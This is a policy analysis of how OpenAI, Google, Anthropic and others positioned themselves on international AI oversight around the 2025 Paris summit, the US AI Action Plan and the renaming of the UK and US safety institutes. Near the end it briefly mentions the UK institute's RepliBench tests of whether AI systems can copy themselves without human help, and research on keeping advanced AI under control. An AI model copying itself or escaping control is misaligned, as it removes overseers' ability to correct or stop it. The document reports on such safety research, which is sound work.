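Microsoft said more about international cooperation. Natasha Crampton, who led its delegation, set out her priorities a week after the summit in Microsoft's *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*. She urged people to read the International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts had published shortly before the summit, and wanted closer links between that research, the network of national safety institutes and the companies' own work. She supported the planned UN scientific panel and welcomed a new reporting scheme under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, through which companies could describe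 how they were following a common code of conduct. Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed up for the scheme.

Everything on Crampton's list depended on research or voluntary disclosure. Her proposals were much weaker than the licensing Microsoft had supported in 2023, though a national regulator would have issued those licences. Internationally, she asked for little more than a scientific panel like the one Suleyman had proposed in 2023.

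The sharpest criticism came from Amodei. In a statement Anthropic published on 11 February, he called the summit a "missed opportunity" and said governments were moving too slowly. He thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030.

Amodei's first concern was keeping democracies ahead in AI. He wanted more attention to cybersecurity and to the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, so that authoritarian states could not use AI to gain military dominance. His second concern was that terrorists would use AI to make biological or other weapons and that AI systems would themselves act dangerously. His third was economic disruption, on which he openly disagreed with Vance. Amodei expected what could be the largest change to the global labour market in history, while Vance had said that AI would never replace human beings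 and that industry leaders who worried about this were missing the point.

On security, Amodei, the summit's main critic among the companies, wanted governments to go beyond the Seoul promises. He asked them to "enforce the transparency of these plans," which would make publishing a framework mandatory, and to help outside evaluators measure the most serious risks. This was stronger than anything OpenAI, Google or Microsoft requested in Paris. But he wanted governments to do this nationally, "for developers building in their countries," with international meetings to coordinate enforcement.

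As in his 2023 testimony, Amodei saw no conflict between staying ahead of authoritarian rivals and managing the risks. But China, one of the few countries able to build the systems he feared, has little reason to accept limits from governments whose first aim is to keep it behind, and he didn't address this in his statement.

He was blunter on the podcast Hard Fork soon afterwards. He said that public officials and company leaders should consider how their words would sound in 2026 and 2027, and that at the summit "some people are going to look like fools" (Reece (2025)).

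None of the four companies took a public position on the American and British refusal to sign. Pichai's speech and OpenAI's post came too early to do so, but Amodei, Altman, Lehane and Crampton did not address it in their later statements or reported remarks either. Little can be inferred from this, because the declaration contained no requests of the companies, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict regulation of AI, had itself urged countries not to sign because the text was so vague. Amodei's restraint towards Vance is more revealing, since he criticised the summit as a whole but not the vice president, who had just dismissed the worries he was describing.

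### Did Paris change their positions?

The companies mostly expressed positions at the Paris summit that they already held. Pichai gave his speech the day before Vance's, and Altman's article in Le Monde appeared even earlier. OpenAI had settled on its main arguments by January, and Google had never committed itself to an international regulator. The companies may well have been adjusting to the new administration, but its views were clear from Trump's first week, before Vance spoke.

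The French agenda explains only some of the cheerfulness, because Microsoft and Anthropic attended the same event and chose to discuss risks and governance. Vance also made it politically riskier to ask for regulation. After Paris, a large company that repeated Altman's 2023 request would have confirmed Vance's suspicion that it wanted to shut out competitors.

In March, Lehane told Axios (2025) that there had been a "pretty significant vibe shift" and that the biggest risk was perhaps "missing out on the opportunity," which was almost exactly what Pichai had said in Paris. That month, OpenAI and Google also quoted Vance approvingly in their submissions on the administration's AI Action Plan. Flattering the vice president is ordinary lobbying, so the policies the companies requested in the same documents are better evidence of what they believed.

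## What did they ask of the US AI Action Plan?

In March 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sent the Trump administration written AI policy recommendations. None asked for an international body with power over developers. OpenAI and Google wanted the federal government to override state laws on frontier models and keep testing voluntary. Anthropic thought testing might have to become compulsory and did not mention state AI laws.

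### The government's question

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested comments on its planned AI strategy on 6 February, a few days before the Paris summit, and accepted them until 15 March. NITRD's federal web page, *Comments Received in Response to*, lists 10,068 responses, which the White House (2025) released in late April.

Few of the submissions on the plan were policy proposals. *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that about 93% came from individuals, most of whom had sent a few unfriendly lines about AI and copyright. Only 721 submissions, all from organisations, were likely to contain substantial ideas. Among these, frontier developers concentrated on global engagement, infrastructure and deregulation, and avoided discussing evidence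 about AI's risks. This is a rough average, because IFP used AI to extract and sort the recommendations and the group of companies was small. Anthropic was an exception and put evidence about risk first. Much of the "global engagement" concerned exports and foreign rules that the companies disliked, so it was less cooperative than the term suggests.

The government asked which policies would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies, so a company might have left out an international agency because nobody had asked about one. Respondents could still recommend cooperation. The Center for Data Innovation warned the government against a "risk-only" mindset but wanted the United States to agree with other countries on safety tests and incident reporting for open-source AI, according to a comparison of the filings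 by the legal website Just Security. The think tank argued that nations could compete on the technology without competing on safety standards.

The companies also wrote these filings for publication and addressed them to an administration whose views they knew. The filings are therefore good evidence of what each company was willing to request in public, but weaker evidence of what its leaders believed.

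### OpenAI's exchange

OpenAI's 15-page filing, dated 13 March and signed by Lehane, developed the bargain it had offered in its January Blueprint. OpenAI (2025) proposed a "framework for voluntary partnership" under the Commerce Department, perhaps run by a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about the risks and abilities of their models, and federal agencies would set up places on their own secure premises to test them. In return, a company would receive:

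- protection from liability, including from state rules on the security of frontier models;
- an easier route to government contracts, particularly in national security;
- classified intelligence about threats, such as Chinese espionage;
- strong protection for any information it shared.

The cooperation would be "purely voluntary and optional." OpenAI did not name a test that any model would have to pass, or explain what would happen if testers found one to be dangerous. The filing endorsed the principle that developers should follow common-sense technical standards and be "held accountable when they don't," but none of its proposals would have given a regulator the power to hold them accountable. In 2023 Altman had wanted an agency to test models so that it could withhold or withdraw licences. Under OpenAI's 2025 proposal, a company that agreed to testing would face fewer legal obligations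 than one that refused.

OpenAI also described a much larger problem than its proposal would have solved. It complained of "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. This figure covers bills on every AI subject, and most state bills never become law. But OpenAI spelled out an exemption only from rules on frontier model security, and its one example was California's SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Unless OpenAI wanted a much wider exemption than it described, most of the 781 bills were irrelevant to its proposal.

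OpenAI did not want new federal duties for developers, but it needed federal legislation to remove obligations under state laws. It conceded in a footnote that only an act of Congress could override those laws. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, reported that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, which is correct only for legislation that creates new duties.

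### China in every chapter

OpenAI's filing has five parts, on regulation, exports, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. OpenAI justified all five by comparison with China. It said the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was "determined to overtake us by 2030," and that the choice was between democratic AI and "autocratic, authoritarian AI." In one passage, it named both autocratic governments and "layers of laws and bureaucracy" as threats to people's freedom to benefit from AGI.

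OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January, was at best equal to several American models but showed that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing." Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a newsletter column whose author disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before DeepSeek became widely known. OpenAI was already making the argument from competition in July 2024, which is consistent with this account.

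OpenAI argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so each new law helps China. The argument has some merit. California could take OpenAI to court, but it could do little about a Chinese model that anyone can download. But a federal safety law would have much the same weakness. If rules that bind only American companies put them at a disadvantage, one remedy is an agreement that binds Chinese companies too. Altman said roughly this to the Senate in 2023, when he testified that regulation had to be global to be effective. In 2025 OpenAI started from the same problem and concluded that American companies should have fewer rules.

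The proposals on exports show how OpenAI now thought about other countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued the "AI diffusion rule," which sorted countries into three tiers according to how many advanced AI chips they could buy. Fewer than 20 were in the top tier and could buy without a cap. Most were in the middle, with limits, and China was at the bottom. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but change who belonged in them:

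- Tier I would take in countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" and were unlikely to let chips leak to China. They would have no cap.
- Tier II would hold only countries with a record of letting chips or other American technology through to China and its partners. They could earn promotion.
- Tier III would be China and a few countries aligned with it, which would be barred from "democratic AI systems" altogether.

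OpenAI explained the scheme in sales terms. It defined the "total addressable market" as the whole world except China and its few allies, and said the US government should help win as much of it as possible. OpenAI also wanted the government to coordinate global bans on Huawei's chips.

Ho and colleagues suggested in 2023 that access to chips could draw countries into an international safety regime. OpenAI also proposed using access to chips as an incentive, but under its proposal a country would qualify by keeping chips away from China and using AI to promote its citizens' freedom. It would not have to regulate AI developers.

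### What OpenAI left international

OpenAI's filing still proposed some international cooperation. It repeated the company's January proposal for a "Compact for AI" among allies, including common standards for protecting data centres and the technology inside them. OpenAI hoped that Tier I governments would coordinate their rules on cybersecurity, vetting staff and guarding model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

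Of the powers OpenAI's founders proposed for an international authority in 2023, only security requirements have a clear counterpart here, and their purpose had changed. The founders wanted strong security around a technology that might be dangerous in anyone's hands, whereas the Compact was meant to keep it out of Chinese hands while the allies built more of it. OpenAI did not mention an IAEA for AI, international audits or limits on deployment.

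It also wanted the government to speak up for American companies in the bodies that set safety and security standards, and to encourage foreign regulators to adopt "pro-growth" policies. On copyright, it more bluntly asked Washington to "prevent less innovative countries from imposing their legal regimes on American AI firms." This is a request for less foreign oversight, though of training data rather than dangerous capabilities.

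OpenAI's filing uses the word "safety" three times, twice in the passage about standards bodies and once in the name of the AI Safety Institute. Platformer counted only one use there and one in Google's filing. OpenAI also wrote of an industry that "approaches artificial general intelligence" but never discussed the possibility that such a system might escape human control, a more telling omission than the scarcity of the word "safety". In 2023 its founders had said the need for an international inspectorate would depend on how capable AI became, and by OpenAI's own account AI was now closer to needing one.

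### Google and the foreign regulator

Google filed its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) on the same day as OpenAI. Google mentioned China much less often than OpenAI did, but it was just as plain about regulation. It argued that AI policy had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" for too long and that this was "beginning to shift under the new Administration."

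Google wanted Congress to preempt state laws that affect frontier models and replace them with a single national framework focused on national security. Unlike OpenAI, it did not propose limiting preemption to companies that cooperated with the government. It accepted regulation of particular uses of AI, such as in hospitals, if existing rules left a gap. It did not want developers to "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users." It opposed mandatory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to bypass a model's safeguards, and preferred the short technical summaries that companies already publish voluntarily.

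For the most capable models, Google wanted the Commerce Department and NIST to create voluntary tests for major risks, write security guidelines and help a private testing industry grow. This would have given government a real role, which Google described in more technical detail than OpenAI did, but developers could have declined every test.

One sentence in Google's filing seems to rule out licensing altogether: "Governments should generally not impose regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models." It comes from a passage about foreign barriers to American business, so Google was mainly asking Washington to resist such rules in Europe and elsewhere. But the word "governments" includes the US government, and "regulatory checkpoints" fairly describes the pre-release tests that Amodei had proposed in 2023 or the licence that Altman had wanted. Google had never requested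 either, so the sentence is not a reversal, though it goes further than not mentioning them.

### "Test once, run everywhere"

Google's most original proposal was for the United States and "aligned countries" to agree on risk thresholds, standards for advanced models and ways to keep models secure. The agreement would include a norm of home-government testing, meaning that a developer's own government tests its models and other countries accept the result.

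Suppose Google has built a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Google would work with American experts on a narrow set of scientific tests for that danger. Once it could show that it had done this, a country that had signed a reciprocity agreement, such as Britain or Japan, would accept the American evaluation and let Google sell the model there without a further government test. In exchange, the United States would accept a British evaluation of a British model.

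The arrangement has practical advantages. A large developer may release several models a year in more than a hundred countries, and repeating the same test in each of them would waste time without making anyone safer. Few governments have the staff to test models well. Governments also know things about weapons that they will not share with foreigners, so an American agency can run tests that no outsider could. Each extra tester with deep access to a model also increases the risk that someone will steal it.

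But Google left out most of what would make such a scheme work. It did not say who would decide which models had dangerous enough capabilities to need a test. It described what happens when a developer "collaborates" with its government but not what happens when a model does badly on a test. It also did not explain whether a foreign government would see the full results or only learn that a test had taken place, or whether that government could still refuse a model if it found the American tests too easy.

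Aviation shows why the last of these questions matters. Countries have long relied on one another's certification of aircraft, and this usually works well. But when Boeing built the 737 MAX, the American regulator left much of the checking to Boeing, and other countries largely accepted its approval. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator insisted on its own review before it let the plane fly again. A home government knows its companies best, but it also wants them to succeed. In 2025 the American government was calling AI a race it had to win.

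Unlike Google's scheme, international inspection would give an outside authority the right to demand access without needing an invitation. The authority could examine anything its mandate covered, including a developer's security and compliance with safety standards, while Google wanted tests "narrowly targeted" at national security. The authority that OpenAI's founders described could also have restricted a model that failed.

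Testing by home governments would also remove some existing checks on developers, whereas an international inspectorate would add one that those governments do not control. Britain's institute was testing American models at the time with the developers' consent, and the EU was about to gain the power to evaluate them without it. Under Google's proposal, neither Britain nor the EU would have had much reason to test a model that Washington had already examined, and the EU would have been expected not to make market access depend on such a test.

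The scheme could have been part of a stronger system in which an international body checks how well each government regulates its own developers, but Google asked only for the national part. Without those checks, a country could attract developers by testing them leniently, and its partners would have already agreed to accept the results. It is also unclear how Chinese models would fit in, since Google's reciprocity covered only aligned countries.

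Google later moved a little towards regulation. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, it suggested that federal policymakers consider a special regulatory organisation for frontier AI, but this would also be an American body.

### Anthropic's conditional rule

Anthropic filed on 6 March, a week before the others. It used much of the same vocabulary, writing that it "strongly supports" the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance" in AI and wants the country to stay ahead of China. It expected systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields as early as late 2026 or 2027, and concluded that the government had to prepare quickly.

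Anthropic (2025) first asked that the government be able to test AI models. It wanted the administration to preserve the US AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements companies had signed with it, to have NIST develop national security tests with the intelligence agencies, and to give the testers classified computers and a team of specialists. The request had substance because the administration was cutting staff at both NIST and the institute at the time.

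Anthropic went further than OpenAI or Google. It wrote that the government should require developers "like Anthropic" to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them, but that the government first needed the means to produce and assess that evidence.

This is a weaker request than Amodei's in 2023, when he asked the Senate to make models pass tests before release and attached no such condition. Anthropic also did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would decide. Evidence in the filing itself arguably met the condition already, or nearly met it. Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support aspects of biological weapons development, a finding it had confirmed in exercises with the American and British institutes. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most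 questions about making biological weapons, even when the user's intent was plainly malicious, though it did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct danger.

The filing's proposal would require a test but would not stop a developer from releasing a model that fails it.

Anthropic had also softened its request since Paris. In February, Amodei had wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans. In the filing's conclusion, Anthropic asked the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they tested and secured their models, and hoped they would arrive at a common standard of disclosure. Platformer thought, plausibly, that Anthropic was presenting AI risk as a national security issue because the administration would accept no other version. The filing came closest to addressing the danger of AI acting on its own when it proposed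 a study of security requirements that might be needed to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks without supervision.

### Agreements about chips

Anthropic's only proposal for binding agreements between countries was about chip smuggling. A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign an agreement with the United States before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 chips from American companies. It would have to align its export controls with American ones, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

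Anthropic also wanted the government to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for sale to China that the existing rules did not cover. The H20 was worse than the best chips at the initial training of a model but very good at generating text, which had become a large part of how developers improved their models. Anthropic objected, too, that countries in the middle tier of the diffusion rule could order up to 1,700 H100 chips at a time, worth about $40 million, without review. These orders did not count towards a country's cap, so a smuggler could place many small ones.

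These would have been the most demanding international rules in any of the three filings, though they would have applied to chips and the countries that bought them, not to developers. They still bear on oversight, because OpenAI's founders had suggested in 2023 that an international authority could track computing power to find the projects it needed to inspect. That would require knowing where the chips were. Anthropic proposed some of the measures needed for this, but for a different purpose, "to widen the U.S. AI lead."

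Anthropic mentioned foreign cooperation mainly when discussing intelligence on adversaries' AI, which it wanted the United States to collect with its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). It did not ask for an international inspectorate or common safety standards among states.

Anthropic's filing does not mention preemption. Its final pages cover the economic effects of AI, including new survey questions for the Census Bureau and a study of how automation might affect tax revenue. The filing mentions state governments only because Anthropic wanted them to issue permits for power plants and data centres faster. OpenAI and Google both made preemption a central request, so Anthropic probably left it out on purpose, but the filing does not give its reasons.

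### The remaining companies

Microsoft, Meta and Amazon filed too. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely studied the responses of 16 large technology firms, including these three. They found that frontier laboratories and internet platforms tended to want speed and little regulation, while older suppliers of business technology more often presented themselves as advocates of responsible AI. They named Anthropic as the notable exception to a general lack of interest in safety. xAI is not among the 16, but it may still have filed. Its owner, Elon Musk, was then working inside the administration and had other ways to make his views known.

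Meta mainly wanted to stay free to give its models away. In the passages Platformer quoted, it argued that if Washington restricted the export of open models, the United States would drop out of the race with China, and DeepSeek and its peers would set the world's standard. *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, a summary by the business news site PYMNTS, adds that Meta warned against restricting open models in general and complained that differing state rules raise costs. None of this was a change from Meta's position in 2023.

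According to PYMNTS, Microsoft asked for electricity, public data, worker training and laws against deepfake fraud. PYMNTS does not mention the licences that Microsoft had supported in 2023. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, set out its position on chips in a separate blog post. According to Meyer, the company wanted more countries in the top tier of the diffusion rule, but also more money to enforce the part that confined the best chips to data centres the government had certified as secure. Microsoft owns data centres all over the world, so it stood to gain from both.

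Amazon, which sells computing power to other developers and builds its own models, urged the White House to lead on international standards that would make countries' rules compatible.

The companies' joint filing put more emphasis on international cooperation than most of their separate ones. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote on 14 March that American leadership on international standards would reduce fragmentation and bring countries closer together on security and governance. It wanted the US government to work more closely with Britain's AI Security Institute and similar bodies. It considered this essential for deploying American models safely abroad and building trust, and useful for finding gaps in the evidence about risks.

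The Frontier Model Forum also favoured government tests before and after release, so long as they remained voluntary. It did not mention preemption, export controls or China. A technical body for safety research would be expected to leave those subjects out, so the omission does not show that its members privately cared less about them. Through the filing, six competitors, including Meta, publicly supported cooperation between safety institutes across borders. That position is somewhat at odds with Google's filing from the day before, because a British institute would have less to do if it had to accept American results.

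### The requests side by side

The table uses "silent" where a company's filing contains no request on a subject. This does not imply opposition, since the company may have left the subject out because the government had not asked about it, because the request would have been unwelcome, or because it had dealt with the matter elsewhere. "Not reported" is even weaker evidence of a company's position, because PYMNTS, Platformer and Meyer describe the requests of Microsoft, Meta and Amazon only briefly, and the filings may contain requests that these sources do not mention.

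| Filing | International inspection | Shared international standards | Mandatory testing | Preemption of state laws | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Silent | Security standards among allies | No, voluntary only | Yes, for companies that take part | Keep the tiers, move more countries into the top one |
| Google | Silent, but wanted other countries to accept home-government tests | Yes, including risk thresholds | No, voluntary tests | Yes, for frontier models | Lighten the burden on cloud companies |
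| Anthropic | Silent | Silent on safety; agreements against chip smuggling | Yes, if evidence of critical risk appears | Silent | Tighten |
| Microsoft | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | More countries in the top tier, stronger enforcement |
| Meta | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Complained about differing state rules | None on open models |
| Amazon | Not reported | Yes, to make national rules compatible | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
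| Frontier Model Forum | Silent | Yes, plus cooperation among safety institutes | No, voluntary tests | Silent | Silent |

No company in the table asked for international inspection. This omission is most significant for OpenAI, which had published a plan for an international inspectorate in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon had not proposed one that year, and Anthropic had backed only a scientific panel without powers. The companies disagreed most clearly on mandatory testing, where Anthropic's position differed from that of OpenAI and Google. Shared standards were the most popular form of international cooperation, probably because they appeal both to companies that fear dangerous models and to those that only want less paperwork.

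### What the July plan adopted

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, begins by declaring that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. Trump signed three accompanying executive orders, on political bias in the government's AI systems, permits for data centres and exporting American AI. The privacy association IAPP notes that, unlike the plan, the orders bind federal agencies.

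The companies received most of what they had jointly requested. The plan promised faster permits, more electricity, more use of AI in government, and support for open models, which was Meta's main concern. It kept the safety institute, by then renamed CAISI, and assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks "in partnership with" their developers, but did not require any developer to submit a model for testing. CAISI would look for dangers such as models aiding cyberattacks or the development of biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also examine Chinese models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had suggested. The plan also called for research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

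The plan did not give OpenAI and Google the exemption from state AI laws they had wanted. Only Congress could preempt those laws, and the Senate had voted overwhelmingly against a moratorium on them three weeks earlier. Instead, the White House told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding certain federal funds, so states with "burdensome" laws might lose money. It added that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws," but did not explain how to distinguish prudent laws from burdensome ones.

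The companies had disagreed on exports, so some of them were bound to be disappointed. In May the Commerce Department had announced that it would withdraw the diffusion rule, which Google had criticised and OpenAI had wanted to revise. The plan emphasised selling complete packages of American chips, models and software to allies, which was close to OpenAI's "commercial diplomacy." It also included stricter enforcement, with features in advanced chips that would reveal their location, and a request that allies match American controls. Anthropic had reason to be pleased with these measures. But a week before the plan's release, the administration had said it would let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again, after blocking the sales in April.

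The plan discusses international bodies under a heading about countering Chinese influence in them. The White House listed several that had proposed rules or strategies for AI, including the United Nations, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and ICANN. It supported cooperation among like-minded countries, but complained that too many of the bodies' efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct that did not reflect American values, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. American diplomats were to use their position in these bodies to argue for innovation and against authoritarian influence.

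The government would therefore attend the meetings to keep the rules light. Google had asked for something very similar in its passage on foreign barriers, as had OpenAI in its remarks about pro-growth regulators. The plan did not adopt Google's "test once, run everywhere" arrangement or propose an international body that could inspect a developer. The list includes ICANN, which Altman had suggested a year earlier as a possible model for governing AI.

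The companies were mostly pleased. Amazon welcomed the plan and said it closely matched the company's own efforts and investments. In an October submission about energy, OpenAI said it was "pleased to see" that the plan recognised how critical AI was to the country. Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it appeared and said many of its recommendations, including those on testing, reflected the company's own filing. But it objected to the sale of H20 chips to China, wanted a federal rule requiring developers to publish how they test their models and manage the risks, and opposed preventing states from acting if Congress did not. It did not object to the plan's passage on international bodies.

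## Why were the British and American safety institutes renamed?

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June, seven weeks before the July plan gave it the job of testing frontier models. The British government said it wanted a clearer focus on national security and crime, while the Trump administration said it wanted to free innovators from restrictive standards. Both bodies continued to test models for dangerous abilities. But the administration also told CAISI to resist foreign regulation of American technology, which made it an unlikely foundation for international oversight.

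### Testing by invitation

Britain and the United States set up their institutes in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. Governments then knew little about frontier models beyond what the developers told them. The institutes hired specialists who could check, for example, whether a model could usefully help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and how easily a user could get round its safeguards.

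In August 2024, the American institute, which was part of NIST, reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it examine their major new models before and after release. The companies also agreed to research risks with it. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

Neither institute had the right to demand a model, read a company's records or delay a release. Even so, Altman and the Frontier Model Forum had both publicly endorsed links between such institutes. These links were among the few international AI safety arrangements that the companies still openly supported.

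### Britain chooses "security"

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also made an economic argument that a stronger institute would raise public confidence in AI, so more businesses and people would use it.

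The institute gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in his department covered those subjects. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

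Most of the institute's work stayed the same, though Kyle's claim in the announcement that it "won't change" is hard to reconcile with a new team and a shorter list of subjects. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start. The announcement omitted one of the original worries, that people might lose control of an advanced AI system. Kyle restored it in his letter, where he cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" and said Britain must not ignore them.

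Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, rightly called the change significant, but the headline overstated it. AI Now, a research institute often critical of the industry, objected instead to the partnership with the defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military and national security uses of frontier AI. It warned that the models' vulnerabilities to cyberattack made such uses dangerous.

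Britain most likely picked a name the new US administration would like for work Britain wanted to do anyway. The change came only three days after Vance's Paris speech, and Axios (2025) presented the British decision as part of the same shift. Kyle may well have chosen the date and the word with Washington in mind. But a government can hardly arrange a new team between two departments in three days, and his reasons match the ones Britain gave for not signing the Paris declaration, which it thought too weak on national security.

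In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the use of AI in public services and scientific research. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had negotiated it, not the institute. Amodei said he looked forward to exploring how Anthropic's assistant, Claude, could help government agencies, and promised to "continue to work closely" with the institute on evaluating models. He did not mention the removal of "safety" from the institute's name. The government hoped for similar agreements with other leading developers, so it was seeking business partnerships with some of the companies whose models it tested.

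### Lutnick's announcement

The American institute survived, although for a while it looked as if it might close. Axios reported that its staff were not invited to the Paris summit, and a week later reports emerged that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune (2025) wrongly judged the institute "effectively done for." On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. The planned name still contained the word "safety" less than a week before the change.

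Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the final name on 3 June. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards." This described the institute poorly, since it had never regulated anyone. He also promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards." Carvao (2025), a Harvard researcher who co-wrote the study of the large firms' filings, called the language "somewhat contradictory."

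Lutnick had been clearer a week earlier at an awards ceremony, where he described roughly what the institute already did. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him as saying that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?" and that "we're not going to regulate it."

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation that the institute's core mission would continue, and credited support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public. A month after the announcement, Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

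MacKenzie's reading fits the centre's testing work, and Carvao's fits its international role. The Commerce Department told CAISI to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. In November 2024 the department had hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. CAISI was now supposed to protect American companies from rules that some other governments in that network might write.

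### OpenAI's design and CAISI's tasks

In its March filing on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute as the home of its proposed voluntary partnership. CAISI's list of tasks, published less than three months later, resembles that design in several ways. The table compares the two.

| OpenAI's design, March 2025 | CAISI's tasks, June 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
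| A single "front door" to the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department, bringing together expertise from across the agencies | Industry's "primary point of contact" in government, inside the Commerce Department, coordinating with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Close |
| Voluntary work with companies on risks and capabilities, including tests on secure federal premises | Voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified tests for national security risks | Close, but no mention of secure premises |
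| Comparison of American AI with that of competitors and adversaries | Evaluation of American and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of competition | Close |
| Checks of foreign models for back doors or malign influence | Checks of adversaries' systems for security holes, back doors and malign foreign influence | Very close |
| Technical standards for evaluating frontier models and guarding against national security risks | Guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help with voluntary industry standards | Close |
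| Classified intelligence about threats, and tools to counter them | Nothing comparable | None |
| Incentives to join, such as easier government contracts and protection for shared information | Nothing comparable | None |
| Protection from liability and from state rules on frontier model security | Nothing comparable | None |

CAISI's international task also resembles OpenAI's requests about standards bodies and foreign regulators, but OpenAI had asked for these things as part of trade diplomacy, not as work for the institute.

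The two lists match most closely on foreign models, where even the wording is similar. Both mention "malign" influence together with "back doors", which are hidden features that would let an outsider make a system misbehave. But these were stock phrases in Washington's debates about Chinese technology, and DeepSeek's success had given officials their own reasons to look for back doors.

Most of the other matches have simpler explanations than OpenAI's influence. The institute had been testing models under voluntary agreements since 2024 and was already writing guidelines, so the Commerce Department could have copied those tasks from its own records. Anthropic and Google had also asked for government testing in their March filings. Vance had complained about foreign regulation a month before OpenAI filed.

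CAISI's list gave it the cooperative tasks but no power to grant the rewards that OpenAI wanted in return. Including those rewards would have been the clearest sign of OpenAI's influence, but their absence doesn't rule it out, because a small centre at NIST could not override state laws or hand out government contracts. OpenAI may also have strengthened ideas that officials already favoured. Establishing that it shaped the list would require drafts or correspondence showing that officials worked from its proposal.

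The companies kept working with both bodies under their new names. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how British and American testers had found weaknesses in their products, which the companies then worked to fix. A developer gets free expert help from such tests and still decides when to release a model, so it has little reason to object to them, whatever the tester is called.

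### Work under the new names

The British institute gave up work on bias, but after the renaming it continued to study the more speculative dangers that people usually mean by "AI safety." In April 2025, two months after becoming the AI Security Institute, it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves without human help. This was one of the dangers Altman had wanted a licensing agency to test for in 2023. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control and acting as people intend, with Anthropic among its backers.

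The American centre has also continued to work on safety, but with less money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

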